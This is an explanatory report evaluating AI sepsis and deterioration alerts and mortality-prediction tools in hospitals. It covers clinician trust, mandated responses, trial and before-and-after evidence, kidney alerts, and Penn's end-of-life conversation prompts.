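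Overworked staff are another possible explanation, since a team too busy to answer an alert may also be too busy to treat the patient well. Adams told Freethink (*A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*) that the team had controlled for as many factors as possible and that such conditions had little influence on how doctors responded. The adoption study mostly supports this, since doctors responded about as promptly when many new patients were arriving. But even after adjustment, doctors wrongly dismissed alerts more often in the evening and overnight, so overwork may still be part of the explanation.

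Faster antibiotics are the most plausible way that confirming alerts could have saved lives. Among 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within a day, the median wait was 1.85 hours shorter when a doctor confirmed the alert within three hours. That difference largely reflects the doctor's opinion, because a doctor who believes a patient has sepsis orders antibiotics. A somewhat fairer comparison counts any response within three hours, including dismissals. The difference was then 1.12 hours, but this still compares doctors who opened the alert page with doctors who did not.

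*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the mortality study a trial, but the study did not assign patients at random. No one could randomly assign doctors to agree with an alert. But a hospital could show alerts on randomly chosen wards, run the software silently on the others, and compare deaths among all patients with sepsis, including those whose alerts doctors dismissed. Such a trial would measure the effect of having the alert, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy it.

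### The company behind the alert

Johns Hopkins licensed the technology to Bayesian Health, whose founder and chief executive is Suchi Saria, according to NEJM AI's *Dr. Suchi Saria on Building AI That Changes Care*. Saria is also a Johns Hopkins professor and a senior author of the adoption study. That paper discloses that she, Katharine Henry and the university are entitled to a share of the revenue, and that the university owns part of the company. An independent team would have more reason to look for errors in the figures, though these interests don't show that there are any.

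The FDA (2026) cleared Bayesian Health's Sepsis Flagging Device in April as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market, which is not a finding that it saves lives. In September Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for the device. Descriptions of the mortality result have also become stronger. The trade magazine 24x7, drawing on a Johns Hopkins press release, wrote that the system "has reduced mortality rates by 18%", but the study found only an association between mortality and how quickly doctors agreed with the alert.

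### What built trust

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed community hospital. TREWS had replaced a pop-up alert that fired on simple rules and kept returning after a doctor had ruled out sepsis. One physician called the old alert "irritating". All 20 preferred TREWS, but they were comparing it with a poor alert.

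None of the clinicians fully understood the model. Some thought it checked whether measurements crossed fixed limits, as the old alert had. They did not expect that knowing how it reached a particular alert would change their decisions, and they rarely had time to explore features such as the stars. They had learned what to expect from the system by watching how it behaved with different patients. Many had started using it because a colleague or department head recommended it, or because they had seen how the developers tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled his or her own.

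Physicians also valued being able to disagree with the alert. They said it might make them consider another diagnosis, but they would follow their own judgement if they still thought it was wrong. The records support this, since doctors at the five hospitals dismissed 62% of the alerts they evaluated. There was also some encouragement to take part, as the technical and clinical teams received weekly emails summarising how each unit was using the alert.

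The interviews are good evidence that clinicians can use a model without understanding its calculations. They are weaker evidence that clinicians don't need to know the reasons for an alert, because every TREWS alert came with a list of measurements and nobody tried the system without one. The adoption study suggests that avoiding a "black box" presentation may have helped. Saria later went further, telling Scientific American in *AI enters the exam room* that people won't use a tool they find "unintelligible". A doctor may not care how the software weighs lactate against pulse but still want to know that lactate set off the alert, so that she can repeat the test.

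No study of TREWS varied the explanations, the endorsements or the freedom to dismiss alerts while keeping everything else the same, so their separate effects are unknown. All the interviewees had used the system for months, and staff who disliked it may have been less willing to be interviewed.

The earlier a correct sepsis alert arrives, the more time it could save, but the less a doctor can see at the bedside to confirm it. Clinicians in the interviews were reluctant to act before symptoms appeared. Some said clinical trials would persuade them, while others said they would need to dismiss an alert and later see the patient diagnosed with sepsis. Yet Bayesian Health promotes its device as the first cleared AI tool to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

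### Trust in alerts about sicker patients

Clinicians surveyed at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta were more cautious. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) asked 57 clinicians, 39 of them from intensive care, whether they would trust AI recommendations for different kinds of patient. For a stable ward patient, 75% said they would, compared with 47% for a ward patient who was getting worse, and 44% each for a critically ill patient in intensive care and an emergency patient without a diagnosis. The last three figures did not differ significantly, so the main difference was between stable patients and the other three groups.

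Similarly, the Johns Hopkins doctors dismissed correct alerts more often when patients were severely ill. But emergency doctors there accepted correct alerts more often than ward doctors did, which is unexpected given the Emory answers. Only 13 of the 57 Emory respondents worked in emergency care, and most of the 57 had never used AI in their clinical work. They were answering questions about imagined recommendations rather than responding to alerts about their own patients.

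Clinicians can have good reason to trust a score less for sicker patients. At Mass General Brigham, for example, the second Epic model was much less accurate at ranking patients by risk in intensive care than in the emergency department. It would make sense for clinicians to be sceptical of that model in intensive care, but if they were as sceptical in the emergency department, they would disregard its best predictions. They can adjust their trust in this way only if the hospital tells them how accurate the score is on their unit.

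In the same survey, 79% agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk, and only 47% agreed that AI gives reliable insights. Several of the Johns Hopkins interviewees also worried about over-reliance, and one had seen colleagues stop assessing patients once a tool told them what to do. Clinicians who know about this danger may still rely on a tool too much.

All 57 rated transparency as important, and 79% said that understanding an AI system's output increases their trust. The Johns Hopkins interviews may differ because the people interviewed had used their system for six months and had seen how often it was right. People judging an unfamiliar system have little to go on except an explanation.

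Darla and colleagues also showed 11 clinicians mock alerts that recommended a different intravenous fluid. Ten preferred an alert that had them opt in to the change over one that had them opt out. Eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI. The versions differed in several ways, so the preferences can't be attributed to a single feature. Leaving out the mention of AI might make an alert more acceptable, but it would also remove a reason for staff to check for the errors such software makes.

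### When staff have to act on an alert

Doctors at Johns Hopkins could dismiss an alert with a click, but nurses elsewhere describe being told to act on alerts. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman who arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The computer flagged sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway, and he refused. A physician who overheard them ordered a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid.

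The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff. The account comes from Hart alone and does not establish that the prediction was wrong; the woman may well have had sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol required after the alert, and a more accurate model would not have prevented the dispute. Because of a related concern, the Johns Hopkins researchers checked whether doctors dismissed correct alerts for patients with heart, lung or kidney disease to avoid the large volumes of fluid in standard sepsis care, but found no clear effect.

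Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, objects to a milder rule there, which requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. Mitchell estimates that about half the alerts are false, and says that checking them takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, that the care team makes the decisions, and that it rigorously tests and monitors the systems. If Mitchell's estimate is right, these alerts are correct far more often than those from any sepsis model at the hospitals described so far. Whether the checks are worthwhile depends on how long they take and what nurses have to leave undone.

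At UC Davis Health, nurses questioned a chest sensor called BioButton that tracked vital signs on a cancer ward. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, said its alerts were vague and nurses usually noticed the sickest patients' decline first. The hospital stopped using the sensor after about a year, saying its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitors.

A rule that staff must look at a patient after an alert is easier to defend than a rule that they must treat. Requiring a look can counter under-reliance, including the overnight dismissals at Johns Hopkins, and takes only time. Requiring treatment forces staff to over-rely whenever the alert or the protocol is wrong for the patient. It also makes acceptance rates useless as a measure of trust, since a nurse who follows an alert under orders may not believe it. According to the FDA's description of sepsis software,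 reproduced in Innolitics (2026), such a device should not be the sole determining factor in assessing whether a patient has sepsis.

Staff can meet that condition only if they can safely disagree with an alert. National Nurses United, a union that has held more than 20 demonstrations over AI in hospitals, wants protection for nurses who override its recommendations, according to OR Manager (2025). Even with TREWS, only doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants could confirm or dismiss an alert. Bedside nurses could examine the patient first and pass the alert on.

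## Deterioration alerts and patient deaths: what trials and before-and-after studies found

Every patient in the Johns Hopkins mortality study had an alert, but other hospitals have compared deaths with and without alerts. Most compared deaths before and after switching the alerts on, and they often reported fewer afterwards. Randomised trials have been less encouraging, with one large exception.

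### An alert that calls the rapid response team

In July 2026, *NEJM AI* published a study of the Epic Deterioration Index by Thomas Nahass, an intensive care physician, and colleagues at RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey and Rutgers University. At RWJBarnabas, a score above 60 sends a message directly to the mobile devices of the rapid response team, who examine the patient. Stanford uses the same index but sends alerts to the patient's own nurse and physician.

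The health system chose this route during a pilot at its main teaching hospital, according to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* (Becker's Hospital Review). A committee that began work in February 2023 checked how often the alerts fired and for whom, then adjusted them because they fired too readily. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes rules that hold back an alert if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. These rules leave the formula unchanged and reduce the number of messages by removing alerts that would give the team no new information.

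RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports on 23,132 patients whose scores reached the highest band at 11 hospitals. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the launch to 18.6% afterwards, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for differences between patients. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

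The raw percentages imply a larger drop in the odds of death, about 24%. Adjustment reduced this to 18%, so the patients treated after the launch were probably a little less likely to die anyway. An 18% drop in the odds would take mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients, compared with one for every 22 based on the raw figures.

### What else changed

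A before-and-after comparison cannot separate an alert's effect from the effects of other changes made at about the same time, and there were several at RWJBarnabas. Andy Anderson, a co-author of the study, told Southwick (2026), in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, that the project showed the need to standardise the rapid response teams and have a full team available day and night. A better-staffed team might have saved lives even without the alert. The health system also trained its clinicians, and during the pilot it was still moving its last hospitals to Epic's records system.

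Launching an alert can also change which patients count as high-risk. Suppose that 1,000 patients cross the alert threshold in the year before the launch and 231 of them die. After the launch, newly trained staff measure vital signs more often and pick up brief abnormal readings, so another 250 patients, who are less ill, also cross the threshold, and 5 of them die. Mortality among high-risk patients falls from 23.1% to 18.9% (236 of 1,250), although the alert has saved nobody. Adjusting for severity corrects this only to the extent that the records show how ill patients are.

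Hospital deaths can also fall because patients die elsewhere. A rapid response team that reaches a dying patient may raise the subject of comfort care, and if the patient then goes home or to a hospice to die, that does not count as a hospital death. Such teams do seem to affect decisions about end-of-life care. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) studied two ward areas of a British hospital before and after alerts began going to the team, and found that "do not attempt resuscitation" orders rose from 99 to 135.

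The extra team visits at RWJBarnabas are unlikely to explain the whole fall in deaths. For every 100 high-risk patients, the team saw about 12 more than before, and about 3 fewer died after adjustment. If those visits were the only cause, roughly one in four would have saved a life, which very few hospital treatments achieve. The team may also have reached some of its other patients sooner, but staffing, training or a healthier mix of patients probably contributed too.

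Gallo and colleagues avoided most of these problems at Stanford by comparing patients whose scores peaked just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, in the same wards and months. A patient who peaks at 66 is much like one who peaks at 64, but only the first sets off an alert. The combined rate of rapid response calls, moves to intensive care and cardiac arrests was about 10 percentage points lower just above the threshold, with a plausible range of about 1 to 20 points. This is decent evidence that the alerts had an effect on patients near the threshold, but not that they reduced deaths. Gallo and colleagues also counted fewer rapid response calls as an improvement, whereas RWJBarnabas aimed to increase them.

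### Remote nurses who screen the alerts

Kaiser Permanente launched its Advance Alert Monitor at 19 hospitals in stages between August 2016 and February 2019. The model estimates a ward patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 12 hours. The staggered launch let researchers compare patients whose scores set off an alert with similar patients at hospitals that didn't have the program yet, whose scores would have set one off.

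*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) reports that 43,949 of 548,838 hospital stays (8%) reached the alert threshold, 15,487 with the program and 28,462 without. After adjustment, patients with the program were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of the alert (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after study because any general improvement in care during those years would also have reached some of the comparison patients, and the 30-day count includes deaths after discharge. However, the study was not randomised, and hospitals may have made other changes when they introduced the program.

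Kaiser's alerts go first to nurses at a remote centre, who read the patient's record and contact the hospital's rapid response team if they see cause for concern. This review can stop some false alarms from reaching the ward.

| | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sends to the remote nurses | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| The remote nurses pass on to the hospital | 18 | 30 | 38% |

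The hospital gets 48 calls instead of 100, and its staff have more reason to believe them because nearly twice the share are right. The remote nurses have to read all 100 records, and they wrongly stop two true alerts. Screening moves the work of checking alerts to people whose job is to do it. Screening may also explain why the Kaiser nurse in Modesto who objected to checking every alert from a central team thought only about half of them were false.

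Remote nurses can't see or touch the patient, so they may stop an alert for a patient with few typical signs in the record, the same sort of alert that doctors at Johns Hopkins wrongly dismissed.

### A model that can decline to predict

COMPOSER, a sepsis model developed at the University of California San Diego, is designed to prevent some false alarms by first checking whether a patient resembles the patients it was trained on. It calculates how unusual the new patient's data are and compares the result with the same figure for stored patients, some with sepsis and some without. If the new patient's data are more unusual than those of, for example, 95% of each group, the model gives no prediction.

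A model that can decline to give an estimate helps when a patient has a rare disease or is missing most blood test results, cases where an ordinary model would return a number regardless. It would not have caught the asthma fault in the pneumonia models, because their training data included patients with asthma. The hospital also has to show staff when the model has declined. Otherwise, a nurse who sees no alert may assume the patient is at low risk when the software has made no estimate.

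*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina et al., 2024) compared outcomes among 6,217 patients with sepsis treated before or after two San Diego emergency departments began using COMPOSER. In-hospital mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative drop of 17%, and the share of patients who received the full standard set of sepsis treatments rose by 5 percentage points. If better compliance were the only cause of the drop in mortality, it would have to have saved more than a third of the additional patients who received the full set, which is hard to believe, although earlier treatment could have helped other patients too. The study also didn't compare COMPOSER with a version that always gave an answer, so it can't show whether abstaining made a difference.

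### CONCERN: a score built on nurses' worry

The main randomised evidence that a warning score can reduce deaths comes from the CONCERN trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 74 units in two American health systems to work with or without the score for a year. Death rates were 0.55% with the score and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients (NEJM Journal Watch). Across 60,893 hospital stays, the adjusted risk of death was 35.6% lower with the score, and stays were 11.2% shorter (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*).

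CONCERN learns mainly from how nurses keep records, because nurses check on a patient more often when they are worried. It uses the frequency and timing of these checks to produce a new score every hour, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. CONCERN's developers say it can identify patients at risk up to 42 hours earlier than other warning systems.

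Epic's first sepsis model seems to have picked up doctors' existing suspicions, so it gave them no new information. But a doctor may not know that the night nurse has been back to a patient's room four times since midnight, and the score based on nurses' activity reflects those visits. The whole team can see this score in the record, and it does not interrupt anyone, so a false alarm does little harm. The method depends on nurses having time to act on their worries, so on a badly understaffed ward, a patient nobody has checked could look safe.

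If the two groups were about equal in size, about 170 patients died in the units with the score and 290 in the units without it. The difference is large, but the researchers randomised units, not patients, and with only 74 units, a few that happened to take sicker patients could have affected the result. Patients in the units with the score were also about a quarter more likely to have an unplanned move to intensive care. Liu, a clinician who reviewed the trial, thinks hospitals should add intensive care beds before adopting the system. The paper has since had a correction. A result this good needs repeating in other hospitals.

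### The kidney alert and the deaths at two hospitals

A randomised trial at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island had very different results. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested a pop-up that appeared whenever a doctor opened the chart of a patient with acute kidney injury, an abrupt fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. The condition causes no symptoms of its own, and doctors often miss it.

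The alert detected existing acute kidney injury rather than predicting it. It used the standard definition, a rise in blood creatinine of 0.3 mg/dl within 48 hours or to 1.5 times the lowest value of the past week. Almost every alert was correct by that definition, and no sepsis model comes close to that accuracy. The pop-up had an option to add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list and a link to a set of low-risk tests, but it did not recommend treatment. Doctors could silence it for 48 hours by agreeing or disagreeing with it.

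The software randomly assigned 6,030 patients to the alert or to usual care. The alert did not help: within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of the others had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. When the researchers analyzed each hospital separately, results at the two non-teaching hospitals differed noticeably from the rest. The teaching-hospital figures below come from subtracting those two hospitals' figures from the totals.

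| Death, dialysis or worse kidney injury | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 20.9% of 2,680 | 21.6% of 2,585 |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 24.3% of 379 | 16.3% of 386 |

Most of the difference at the non-teaching hospitals came from deaths. Among patients with the alert, 59 died (15.6%), compared with 33 among those without it (8.6%).

The alert may have led doctors to give harmful treatment. Across the trial, 38.4% of patients with an alert were ordered intravenous fluids within a day, compared with 34.8% of the others, and fluid can be dangerous if the heart or kidneys can't cope with it. But Wilson and colleagues found that the changes in care they recorded did not appear to account for the deaths.

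Alert fatigue is not a good explanation either. The same doctors treated patients with and without the alert, so a doctor worn out by pop-ups would have been worn out for both groups. To harm only the alert group, the alerts would have had to interfere with the care of the patients they were about, for instance by interrupting a doctor who had opened the chart to order something urgent. Patients triggered about 38 alerts each, counting the silent ones in the usual-care group, so there were many opportunities for this to happen. Non-teaching hospitals also have fewer trainees and specialists available to decide how to respond to a warning, which would explain why the alert did not help there, but not why it did harm.

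Chance could also explain the difference between teaching and non-teaching hospitals. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, in a protocol written before the alert began at any hospital where they later saw harm, but they chose this split after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and one of them will often show a striking difference by chance. The P value for the difference in the alert's effect on deaths was 0.001, and multiplying it by 31 as a crude correction gives about 0.03. A test across all six hospitals, which needs no choice of groups, gave 0.05. The difference also came partly from patients without the alert, who did considerably better at the non-teaching hospitals than at the teaching hospitals, while patients with the alert did somewhat worse.

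That difference does not prove harm, but it is too large to dismiss. Chance probably made it look larger than it was, and there may be a smaller real effect.

An outside board reviewed the trial's safety four times but did not analyze the hospitals separately, so it could easily have missed a problem confined to two of them. The ethics committees had waived patients' consent because they thought the alert was unlikely to affect anyone's welfare.

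In other research on kidney alerts, non-randomised studies reported more favourable results than randomised trials. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a report of a later trial, counts ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which found that patients did better with alerts. The three earlier randomised trials had less favourable results, and one found that surgical patients received more dialysis when alerts were used. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, though kidney injuries were less likely to get worse.

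Wilson's group then tried an alert for patients taking a drug that could damage their kidneys further. This alert gave doctors something definite to do, which was to stop the drug. In a randomised trial of more than 5,000 patients, doctors did so more often, and one subgroup of patients did better, according to Zoler, in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*. A benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence, for the same reason that harm in one is.

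### Accurate scores that change nothing

Trials of two other accurate scores also found no benefit to patients. *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, a review of warning tools, describes a 2013 trial by Bailey and colleagues of 19,116 patients at one American hospital. Patients who set off the alert were much more likely than other patients to die or move to intensive care. But patients whose alerts were sent to the nurse manager did no better than patients whose alerts the hospital withheld.

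The MARS-ED trial, reported in May 2026, tested a machine-learning score in emergency care. The score had an AUROC of 0.84 and predicted patients' outcomes at least as well as clinicians' intuition. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that it changed the treatment plan for only 1 of 644 patients. Admissions and length of stay were similar in both groups. Doctors had presumably already acted on most of the information the score provided.

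A warning score may also save lives without being the most accurate one available. The Epic Deterioration Index may have done so at RWJBarnabas, but Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six warning scores at seven hospitals and found that it ranked patients' risk slightly less accurately than the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which a nurse can add up by hand.

A more complex model may be worth using for high-risk patients. *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 2,080,765 hospital encounters in Denmark. The researchers compared NEWS with a machine-learning model that also used laboratory values and medical history to predict death within 24 hours. Across all patients, the model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 than NEWS did. Among patients with a NEWS of 7 or more, it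 identified 78.1 more per 10,000, or about one for every 128 patients.

Part of that contrast is expected because deaths are far more common among high-scoring patients, so a better model has more of them to find. Much of the information in NEWS has also already been used to place patients in that group, so other data can add more. The study used past records, so it shows whom the model would have identified, not whether anyone could have saved them. Still, it supports running a simple score on everyone and reserving the complex one for patients who already look ill.

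A language model's risk estimates can become less accurate when it sees its own earlier ones. These scores do not have that problem; the Epic index, for example, calculates each score afresh from the record. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked a model to estimate repeatedly whether intensive care patients would soon need drugs to raise their blood pressure. When the model could see its earlier estimate, its average error rose by 3.4 percentage points. In a similar test about ventilators, changing the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 points, even though the patient data were the same. Zeng and Zhang tested only fairly small open models, and the main one ranked patients little better than guessing, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the leading systems.

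### The model's share and the team's

Pooled results leave the size of these systems' benefit uncertain. Chua, Azimirad and Chia (2025), in *Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems*, reviewed 18 studies, only two of them randomised. Deaths were 20% lower with automated alerts, but the confidence interval ran from 38% lower to 5% higher. Cardiac arrests fell by 40%, based on only two before-and-after studies.

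*Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) included only randomised trials. It estimated an odds ratio for death of 1.22 for predictive models, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31. That interval is compatible with the benefits reported at RWJBarnabas and Kaiser, but also with a doubling of the odds of death. The analysis covered 13,716 observations, so it cannot have included CONCERN's 60,893 stays. The review left hazard ratios, the form in which CONCERN reported its main result, out of the pooled estimate. The other trials are too small to show whether predictive models save lives.

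The British system studied by Subbe and colleagues had no predictive model and simply relayed abnormal vital signs to the rapid response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%), a relative drop of about a fifth, almost the same as the unadjusted drop at RWJBarnabas. Both are before-and-after studies with the same weaknesses, but the similarity suggests that much of the benefit comes from getting skilled staff to the bedside, whatever prompts them to go. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author at RWJBarnabas, similarly said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

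The model's alerts still determine which patients the team sees, and a team that spent its day on false alarms would reach fewer patients in time. CONCERN is the best evidence that a model can do more than direct a team, since its units received new information but no new team. It gave doctors information they did not already have, which the kidney alert and the MARS-ED score do not seem to have done often.

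To measure how much the score and the response each contribute, researchers would have to vary them separately, giving some wards a better score, some a better response team, some both and some neither. None of these studies did this. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the published plan for a Korean trial in which clusters of patients switch to an AI warning system in random order. The trial should show much more clearly whether the whole package works, but not which part of it is responsible. For now, a hospital whose rapid response team is short of staff at night would probably gain more from adding night staff than from buying a more accurate score.

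## Mortality predictions that prompt conversations about the end of life

Cancer clinics in the University of Pennsylvania Health System (Penn) use a model that predicts patients' risk of death to remind clinicians to ask patients what they want from their care while the answer can still affect it. In a randomised trial, the reminders led to many more of these conversations. Withholding treatment because of the same predictions would be dangerous. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the model also began to miss more of the patients it was meant to find.

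### A weekly list and a text message

Most cancer patients die without a recorded discussion of their goals, partly because doctors overestimate how long patients will live. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which oncologists identified fewer than half of the patients who would die within 6 to 12 months.

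Every Thursday, Penn's model estimates the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Each clinician gets an email with a link to a list of up to six of their highest-risk patients, all with a risk of at least 10%. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminds the clinician to consider a serious illness conversation, a structured talk about how the patient understands the illness and what matters most to them. Clinicians can opt out of the reminder for any patient. The email also shows how many of these conversations the clinician has held recently and how that compares with their colleagues.

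Penn tested the program in 2019 with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. All clinics started without the program and adopted it in random order, a stepped-wedge design that let researchers compare clinics already using it with those still waiting. Over 16 weeks, clinicians documented a conversation for 3.6% of flagged patients' visits without the program and 15.2% with it.

*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the results to 40 weeks and 20,506 patients.

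| | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients' visits with a recorded conversation | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Other patients' visits with a recorded conversation | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Patients who died and had a recorded conversation | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
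| Hospice care before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

In the raw figures, the odds of a conversation with a flagged patient were 4.5 times as high with the program as without it. This overstates the effect, because after adjustment for clinic and period the odds were 2.6 times as high. That is still a large effect for a list and a text message, but most of the patients who died while the program was running had no recorded conversation.

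The fall in late cancer treatment is less certain. The odds of such treatment were about 30% lower in the raw figures and 75% lower after adjustment, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model. Only 24 patients in the comparison group had received late treatment. The researchers found no difference in the four other end-of-life outcomes they examined.

### The prediction or the reminder?

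The trial tested the list, the emails and the texts together, so it can't show how much the prediction contributed. Clinicians had received weekly emails comparing them with colleagues for about a year before the trial, which suggests that such comparisons alone had not achieved much.

Knowing a patient's prognosis may not be enough to prompt a conversation about the end of life. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) showed 51 oncologists three hypothetical patients with advanced lung cancer, first without a prediction and then with one from a hypothetical algorithm. The share of accurate prognoses rose by 21 percentage points from 55%. But the share of cases in which oncologists recommended a conversation about future care rose by only 1.3 points, and referrals to palliative care, which aims to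 relieve symptoms and distress, rose by 0.7 points.

The gain in accuracy partly reflects how much the oncologists copied the algorithm. A prognosis counted as accurate if it was within a third of a prognostic index's estimate, and the algorithm's predictions in months were ranges around that same estimate. All the algorithm's predictions were right, so the study could not show whether oncologists would also have followed wrong ones.

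In a later trial with 4,450 high-risk patients, every clinician received messages identifying those patients. Some clinicians also received comparisons with colleagues, and some patients filled in a short questionnaire before their appointment to prepare them for the conversation. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* reports only a marginal improvement from adding both the comparisons and the questionnaire. Most of the benefit in the earlier trial may therefore have come from naming particular patients shortly before their appointments.

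### What a false positive costs

By the end of the Penn study, 795 of the 2,261 patients the model had flagged (35%) had died, compared with 3.4% of those it had not flagged. The other 1,466 flagged patients were still alive, so there were almost two false positives for every true positive.

That is accurate enough to prompt a conversation. A threshold of 10% implies that a clinician is willing to hold nine conversations early for each one that could not wait. An early conversation takes time and may upset the patient, but the patient loses no treatment. In an earlier trial, giving clinicians a guide to these conversations reduced patients' anxiety and depression, although neither Penn paper measured patients' mood.

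If a hospital had instead stopped chemotherapy for everyone the model flagged, the 1,466 survivors would have lost their treatment, and some would have died as a result. If doctors would accept wrongly stopping treatment at most once for every 19 correct decisions, the model would have to be right about at least 95% of the patients it flagged.

| Action after a flag | False positives accepted | PPV needed | PPV measured |
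|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a conversation | 9 for each true positive | 10% | 35% |
| Withhold treatment (invented limit) | 1 for every 19 true positives | 95% | 45%, at a stricter threshold |

The 45% comes from an earlier test of the model with an alert threshold of 40%. According to Physician's Weekly, the model flagged 2.5% of patients in that test, and 45.2% of those died within 180 days, so more than half of the patients with the highest predicted risk were still alive six months later. The stricter threshold would be worse for prompting conversations because, judging from the same figures, the model flags only about 27% of the patients who die.

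A more accurate model would not make it safe to withhold treatment. Suppose two patients each have a 40% risk of dying within six months if they receive chemotherapy, but without it the first patient's risk would be 42% and the second's 85%. A perfectly calibrated model gives both a score of 40%, yet stopping treatment would barely change the first patient's risk of death and would more than double the second's. Like the pneumonia models, Penn's model was trained on patients who had received the usual care, so its score does not distinguish between these two patients. If doctors withheld treatment from a patient with a high score and the patient died as a result, the death would also appear to confirm the score.

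A conversation is safer because the patient and doctor can add information the model lacks. The doctor can explain what chemotherapy might achieve, and the patient can say whether a few more weeks at home matter more than a chance of a longer life.

A referral to palliative care falls between the two uses. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic referrals at 15 clinics in Tennessee, with 562 patients who had advanced lung or digestive cancers. The software selected patients by a score for palliative care need, based on national guidelines, rather than by predicted risk of death. A coordinator offered each patient a visit unless the clinician objected within 48 hours. Clinicians objected for about one patient in ten, and 63% of the rest accepted.

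In the clinics with automatic referrals, 44% of patients saw a palliative care specialist, compared with 8% in the other clinics. Among patients who died, 6.5% of those in the automatic-referral clinics received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% of those in the other clinics. Quality of life did not improve, but only about half of the patients who filled in the first questionnaire completed a later one. The clinics probably offered extra help to many patients who didn't need it, but those patients could decline.

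### When patients stopped coming in for tests

Penn's model became less sensitive during the pandemic. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 237,336 visits from January 2019 to December 2020, including phone and video appointments. Before March 2020, the model flagged 58.8% of the patients who died within 180 days. From June to December 2020, it flagged 42.3%. The share of visits it classed as high-risk fell from 35.0% to 28.2%, although the overall death rate was about the same.

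Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that the model got 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die. That figure matches the fall in the share of visits the model flagged, but sensitivity, which matters for a patient who needed the conversation, fell by 16.5 points. Ravi Parikh, who led the study, said the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation.

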